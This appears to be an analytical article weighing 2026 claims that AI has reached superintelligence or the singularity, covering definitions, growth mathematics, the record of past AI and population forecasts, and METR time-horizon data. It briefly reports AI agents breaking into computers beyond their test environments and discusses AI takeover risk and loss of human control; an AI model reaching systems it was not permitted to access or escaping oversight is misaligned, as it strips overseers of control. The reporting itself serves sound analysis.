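# Is AI close to godlike power? How to judge claims about superintelligence and the singularity

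## What is being claimed when AI is called godlike?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The technological singularity is a more loosely defined point in history when machine intelligence drives change so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed both ideas between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly as speculation about a distant future. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began using these terms to describe the present.

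### The statements

Ian Hogarth, a British investor, did much to popularize the phrase "God-like AI" with an April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race to build it. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He said nobody had built one yet.

By 2026 others were describing the singularity in the present tense. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on a podcast in July, saying "we are now in the singularity". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", a remark The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates to May. Kahn reports no evidence from Altman or Hassabis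 alongside these remarks.

Altman had made a fuller case a year earlier, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had begun and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. His evidence was that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that AI tools were helping to build the next AI tools. He also suggested that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because so many people relied on it every day. Wide use does not make ChatGPT godlike, since search engines and electricity grids are widely used too.

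Some of the most concrete figures came from outside the AI companies. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments firm Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Kahn gives the figures behind this claim: the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These are striking figures about small businesses, but they are little evidence of how intelligent any machine is.

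"The singularity is here," Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Clark (2026) was slightly more cautious in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, where he wrote of "the early stages of the singularity" because AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He expects a loop in which better AI speeds up discovery, discovery improves technology and infrastructure, and these improvements allow better AI. The $44 trillion in the headline is the size that the American economy might reach by 2030 in an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, compared with a little over $30 trillion now. The figure is calculated from assumptions about AI,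 so it isn't evidence that those assumptions are right.

On the weekend of 21 and 22 November, Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted by Mint. He was replying to a joke about a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced the proof, which he had made with the company's AI, Claude, and other mathematicians had not yet checked it. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes an earlier post in which he did offer evidence, pointing to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

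Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published something closer to an argument on the same day. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Riemann Hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever set themselves, and an AI has helped to prove it.
2. Something similar happened in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to ace a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its raw reasoning was already beyond what most engineering and business work demands. Over the next two years developers supplied the missing context and know-how, and AI became very good at coding.
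3. AI research is less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. So the models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research".
4. People would then struggle to keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

The post's most extravagant phrase belongs to the last step, where Wang, as quoted by TheWrap, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He was describing a hypothetical machine, not an existing system. The "1000x" also has no unit. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a thousandfold IQ has no clear meaning, though a machine could meaningfully be called a thousand times faster or be run as a thousand copies at once.

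A day later Wang added that "this path is not inevitable". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pairs this remark with Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months.

### Models, agents and self-improvement

An AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one in OpenAI's GPT series, is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, often billions. A training process adjusts these numbers automatically, step by step, until the program does well on large amounts of text and practice problems. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action.

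Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does about as well as people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Live Science defines it as human-level reasoning in any discipline, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires work as good as the best human's, a much higher standard. Superintelligence is well above both standards.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. *Anthropic Co-Founder*, Gillespie's (2026) interview with Clark, describes it in its strong form, as AI's ability to build itself without human input. In 2025, Altman described a weak form, a larval stage of self-improvement that he said was not the same as an AI autonomously rewriting its own code. If the strong form made capability rise rapidly and ever faster, the result would be an intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician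 I. J. Good set out in 1965.

### Four meanings of "singularity"

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This is a claim about how much human life changes. Such a change does not require thinking machines, since nuclear weapons, which both men had worked on, could have caused it.

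Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the singularity a claim about what people can know. In his 1993 essay, it follows from the creation of minds greater than ours and is the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". If such minds make the important decisions, foreseeing the future means foreseeing their choices, and anyone who could do that reliably would need to be about as clever as they are.

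Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* treats the singularity much more like a trend. Kurzweil expects technology to improve at an accelerating pace, machine intelligence to pass the combined intelligence of humanity, and people to merge with their machines, and he gives dates for this. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out that this is in tension with Vinge's view, because Kurzweil extrapolates past the arrival of superhuman minds and Vinge thinks nobody can predict what happens after that.

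In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. The function 1/*x* has one at zero.

One of these singularities can easily happen without the others. Suppose AI research accelerates for five years and then levels off because of a chip shortage, by which time machines are far better than any human expert. Vinge's singularity may well have happened, but the mathematical one has not. If Kurzweil's trends instead continue on schedule and people see each step coming, his singularity happens without Vinge's.

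Reports of Clark's lecture define "singularity" differently. A shortened Reuters account, published by Report as *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP* (2026), explains his use of the word as AI development outpacing human control. But Clark also said that AI remains under human control, according to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, a Polish report of the same lecture. He would be contradicting himself under the Reuters definition, but not under the one he gave. He took that definition from Vinge, and Kahn reports it as AI speeding up science to a pace people will struggle to follow.

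A popular comparison with black holes makes the question harder to settle. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape a black hole, and Clark used the same words in the title of his lecture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week quotes, that someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing when crossing the boundary. The comparison may be accurate, but it means that an ordinary-looking world would not be evidence against the claim, so the claim has to be tested some other way.

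### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Speakers often say "exponential" and "singularity" in the same breath. In the mathematical sense the two exclude each other.

A quantity *x* grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size: d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. It then doubles in a constant time, and it can become enormous but is always finite. Hyperbolic growth has stronger feedback. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², so a quantity that has doubled grows four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from *x*₀, the solution is *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*). The denominator reaches zero at a finite time, *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), and *x* grows without limit as *t* approaches this point, which is called the singularity.

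Here are both kinds of growth from a starting value of 1, with a first doubling that takes one year:

| Time (years) | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | no finite value |

The columns are identical after one year, so someone who had seen only that first doubling could not tell which process was running. With noisy data, the uncertainty would last longer. The final entry can't be taken literally, because no real quantity becomes infinite. Something runs out first, such as chips, electricity or problems worth solving, and the equation stops applying. A hyperbolic fit is a reason to expect some kind of break near the date when the equation reaches infinity, but it can't be used to predict what the break will look like.

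Altman's July remark seems inconsistent with this. He said that we are in the singularity, "this is the moment", but also that the change is "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no special moment. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on such a curve, it looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are.

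### Five claims in one word

"Godlike" runs together at least five claims:

1. AI beats the best people at some tasks.
2. AI beats the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is superintelligence.
3. AI improves itself at a rising pace, without people.
4. AI can get what it aims at in the physical and economic world.
5. AI's power has no limit.

Claims 1 and 2 are about capability, meaning what a system can do when it has the access and tools a task needs. Claim 4 is about control, the power to bring about chosen results in physical, social or economic systems, even against resistance. Most of the confusion in this debate comes from people using evidence for one of the five claims to support another.

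IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, so it met claim 1 but not claim 2. Wang tries to get from the first claim to the second by arguing that once an AI has solved the hardest problem, the easier ones should follow. This works only if difficulty is a single scale, so that an AI that can solve the hardest problem can solve all the others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject that assumption in a passage that The Week quotes. They write that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks" and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Wang partly concedes this when he says that the remaining obstacles to AI greatly surpassing people everywhere are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His precedent counts in his favour, because AI became skilled at competition mathematics before it became skilled at coding.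 But by his own account coding took about two more years of work, and in many fields an experiment takes far longer than running code.

Claim 2 does not imply claim 3 either. An AI better than every human researcher, working in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, would still have to wait for each training run to finish. If every improvement is also harder to find than the last, progress may be fast and steady, or fast and then slower. Claim 3 could also start to come true before claim 2, since an AI could be superb at AI research and mediocre at law. Claim 3 requires the pace of progress to keep rising. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic in October 2026 ran at about twice its earlier rate, according to Shapira in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. That is a large increase, but a single increase is not enough for claim 3.

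Clark unintentionally gave a good example of what can slow the step from self-improvement to control. He told Gillespie that Anthropic had helped the makers of the drug Ozempic cut the processing and formatting of clinical-trial results from about two months to a week. But patients still have to take the drug, and better software doesn't make their bodies respond faster. Control also depends on whether people can resist. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, argues that people can still switch these systems off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks shutting down a large population of capable agents would be harder than it sounds. Benchmark scores won't settle their disagreement about claim 4.

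Even full control of the world economy would not make claim 5 true. An AI that ran every factory and army on Earth still could not get a message to Mars in less than about three minutes, even when Mars is closest, because light takes that long.

### Where the speakers stand

| Speaker | Presents as true now | Presents as coming or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2023 | nothing beyond 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
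| Altman, 2025 and 2026 | 1, and a weak form of 3 with people involved | 2 and a stronger 3 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | unclear; "foothills" suggests 1 | unspecified |
| Clark, October 2026 | 1, in science | a feedback loop close to 3 |
| Wang, November 2026 | 1 | 2 and 3, with 4 as a danger |
| Musk, November 2026 | 2 | unspecified |

These placements involve some guesswork, especially for Hassabis, but nobody in the table asserts claim 5. Even Hogarth, who used the word "God-like", described a machine that fits claims 2 to 4. Only Musk says outright that claim 2 is already true, and the feats he has pointed to, the solved problems and the break-ins, are mostly evidence for claim 1. The break-ins are also slight evidence for claim 4, since the agents got into computers that their makers had not meant them to reach. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-ins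 mainly showed how badly the companies had sealed off their test environments.

Critics complain about this guesswork. Marcus wrote after Altman's podcast that, so far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He then tried the available definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control and that people have not merged with computers. To test the claim that a machine can outdo any expert, he listed ten things that an AI at the level of the best humans should be able to do, taken from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counted no more than two within reach of current systems. He made that count in the summer, before the autumn's mathematical results. He allowed that Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer claim. The Collisons also admit the problem, calling the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" term in their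 letter. The complaint applies more to Musk than to Clark, who gave a definition in October that is clear enough for people to argue about whether science has met it.

Claims this large can still be clear. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures that Christiano gave in November. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He makes three forecasts. He expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research (claim 3). He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything (claim 2). And he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (claim 4). The first forecast will have come true or failed by the end of 2028.

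## How have earlier singularity forecasts turned out?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the early forecasts were far too optimistic. Sceptics have also made poor predictions, especially in the last ten years or so, but their mistakes are harder to find because few of them named a year.

### Dated forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
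|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | Computers fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation | about 2000 | failed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | failed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | failed |
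| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | failed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer equals the human brain | 2030 | partly right (hardware) |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots | 2020s | partly right (hardware) |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 | open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI that passes a Turing test | 2029 | open |
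| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | open |

Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made a forecast so clear that it is easy to check. In 1985 there was plenty of work that no machine could do, such as tidying a kitchen.

Good's forecast is a bit harder to judge. It counts as failed because no ultraintelligent machine existed in 2000, but he claimed only that one was more likely than not by then. If he meant a 55% chance, he also saw a 45% chance that there would be none. It takes dozens of forecasts like this to tell whether someone's probabilities are accurate.

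Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly forecast hardware. He estimated how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina and scaled this up to the size of the brain. His 1988 estimate was 10 trillion operations a second. In 1998 he raised it to 100 trillion but still expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. High-end gaming graphics cards, which cost about $2,000, now run at roughly that speed, so he was about right on hardware. The humanlike robots he expected to follow haven't arrived.

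Vinge made two forecasts in his 1993 essay. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast is still open. He also said people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but nobody can yet judge whether people had the means by then. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2029 by enlarging the kind of neural network that existed in 2023, there is a decent case that they did.

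Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 also differ in how clearly they can be tested. In 2002 he made a bet on the 2029 forecast with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and they wrote down how many judges there would be and how long each would talk to the machine. For 2045, he wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing, measured in calculations per second. But human life could become unrecognizable long before computers reach that number, or still be recognizable after they do.

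### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

A singularity forecast about human population, not machines, came due three weeks ago. In *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their published equation makes the forecast worth working through.

Let *N* be the number of people and *a* the growth rate per person, so that d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, as it does when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and the population then levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger society might master its environment better than a small one. They therefore let *a* rise with a power of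 *N* and estimated that power from the data.

They had 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting power was about 1.01, so d*N*/d*t* is proportional to *N*^2.01, which is very close to the simple hyperbolic case. If the exponent were exactly 2, then 1/*N* would fall in a straight line over time, and the population would become infinite on the date when this line reached zero. The full fitted formula is:

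*N*(*t*) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula's typical error was about 7% over two thousand years. The exact day was partly a joke, since the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, but the estimate was fairly stable. The three authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence available to him, could have got within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They also cheerfully pointed out a warning sign in the formula, which when run backwards gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

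Here is the formula at the start of four years, beside United Nations estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) describes the model as exponential, which understates the growth it predicted. Even constant growth of 2% a year from 3 billion in 1960 would have produced just under 10 billion people by 2020, more than the actual population.

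The forecast looked good for a long time. World population was above the predicted curve in 1975, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993.

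Yet the population growth rate had stopped rising decades earlier. According to UA.News, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts its peak in the early 1960s. Under the formula, the rate should have kept climbing, to 1.9% a year in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate was still close to the formula's in 1975, but by 2000 it was below 1.5%. Because the population started out above the curve, anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed nothing wrong for about thirty years.

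More people produced more ideas and more food, which kept more children alive and made the population grow faster. This loop broke when parents began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) lists the usual reasons: fewer children died, so parents needed fewer births to raise a family, while contraception spread and people moved to cities. Humanity could have fed a larger population, but parents wanted smaller families. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

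The 1960 authors had themselves written that the birth rate would have to fall to about half, with families of just over two children, to avoid the outcome they forecast. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Government policies contributed to the fall, most of all in China, but much of it came from families' own decisions.

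Von Foerster's population curve had two thousand years of data, a sensible mechanism behind it and three decades of success after publication, and it still failed. Most curves of AI progress cover less than ten years, so a close fit is much weaker evidence that they will continue. The population curve failed without hitting any physical limit, because parents chose to have fewer children. If a curve of AI progress depends on investors buying more chips every year, it can likewise end because investors change their minds. The slowdown will probably appear in the growth rate before it appears in the totals.

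The slowdown in population growth doesn't mean that AI progress is about to level off. Parents had good reasons to want fewer children, but a company with a profitable AI has good reasons to run more copies of it. In *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander argues that population growth used to turn wealth into more researchers, that this stopped in the 1960s, and that AI might start it again by turning money into researchers directly. If he is right, falling birth rates would no longer limit the feedback loop between wealth and research. Growth can also matter without becoming infinite. The world's population has more than doubled since 1960, even though the forecast was wrong.

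### Ninety-five predictions

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the boldest ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader collection, which two researchers assembled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 forecasts to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

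The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasters often differed by fifty years. The one cluster was 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, where about a third of the predictions fell. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This timeframe is convenient for forecasters because AI is near enough to make their work exciting, but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction until their careers are nearly over.

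Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence of a bias, which seems right, since two thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

A forecast of "about twenty years" will eventually be right for whoever makes it twenty years before the singularity. Someone who said it in 2010 meant a date between about 2026 and 2035, so that forecast hasn't failed yet.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and one of its categories was "expert authority". As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

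Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years out. The samples are small, and we can't tell from the dates which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

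There are still good reasons to doubt expert dates. People get good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for a single result. Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which depends on a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though they guessed from the problem's age that a proof probably wasn't coming soon. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive when computer speed matched the brain's, which works only if no new ideas are needed.

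Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law fit the data poorly. A looser version, in which people prefer a date they will live to see, would need a different test. Even if that version held, forecasters' wish to see AI wouldn't make its arrival less likely.

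### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published more predictions that can be scored than almost anyone. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed all 147 predictions he counted for 2009. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct and 78% were correct to the year. When asked for one he got wrong, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

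Other people graded the predictions less generously. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group did the same separately. Years later, 34 volunteers rated the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Scorer | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
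|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 14% at most |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | the same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions in one book, while Armstrong counted 172 in the same book. How predictions are divided can change the accuracy score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50% if the halves count as two predictions, but a miss if they count as one.

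A few predictions also came true for reasons unrelated to his theory. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, which was wrong at the time but arguably became true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has scored several futurists, checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited as evidence for the 86%, and found only 7% of it accurate. He thinks Kurzweil expects exponential growth almost everywhere and rounds the data up to fit. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. At that rate, the average person's remaining years would never run out. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of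 more than a year per year to 2029.

Whether a score of 30% or 42% is bad depends on how bold the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan bets against other people's wild claims. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair for the predictions for 2009, but those for 2019 did worse. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is a separate matter. It looked extreme in 1999, but many forecasters now take dates close to it seriously.

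### Sceptics who were wrong

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong by beating the world champion in 1997.

Sceptics then moved on to the board game Go, which has far more possible positions. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. Specialists were surprised too. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten more years.

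Self-driving cars came later than Kurzweil predicted but earlier than the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane expected. In 2004, Levy and Murnane argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for it. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. The two economists were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules, but engineers increasingly trained their systems on examples instead.

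Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 forecasters whose deadlines passed, all but one of whom had expected AI too soon. Keenable picked these forecasts because they had missed, so the list doesn't show how often forecasts fail or whether optimists are wrong more often than sceptics. It also favours sceptics, because someone who says AI is "a long way off" has no deadline to miss. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019) puts dates running up to 2050 on his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he reviews them every January. However, he judges his own predictions, as Kurzweil does.

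Numerical forecasts have also been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, but a Google model scored 50%.

A larger study had much the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did much better than either group expected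 on MATH, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The forecasters' habit of assuming slow change, which works well on most subjects, probably hurt them here.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The median is the middle answer, so the problem is with the typical view and not just a few doubters. This is a reason to raise one's own expectations for benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because an expert who guesses too low on every test could still be right that AI will take much longer to do useful work in the world.

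## Which measurements show how fast AI capability is growing?

Tests like MATH, where AI did much better than forecasters expected, stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. METR avoids this problem, at least for a while, by measuring how long a task AI can complete. This measure, the time horizon, is plotted in the best-known chart in AI, and many arguments that superintelligence is near start from it. Two useful checks on the chart are an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, and how quickly models have mastered the hardest individual tests.

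### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. It measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
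2. An AI agent attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check the suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on tasks of each length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

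*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

A larger *β* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *β*. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h*/4^(1/*β*), so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on *β*.

This ratio can be large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, which would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That estimate isn't reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take very many short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. But the model fails one time in five on half-hour tasks, so "can do five-hour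 tasks" describes it poorly.

Retrying only partly makes up for a 50% success rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the mixed third, so even with unlimited retries GPT-5 would complete about two thirds of the tasks. Someone would also have to recognize which attempt had worked.

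### How fast the horizon is growing

Most of the values in this series come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Opus 4.5 is rounded, and the last value is METR's lower bound for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
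| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

People quote very different doubling times for this growth, mostly because they start counting in different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. METR (2026) then published a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated three doubling times from it.

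| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while 89 days means a factor of about 17. The shorter estimates may be closer to the current pace, but they depend on fewer models and on the longest tasks, where the measurements are least reliable.

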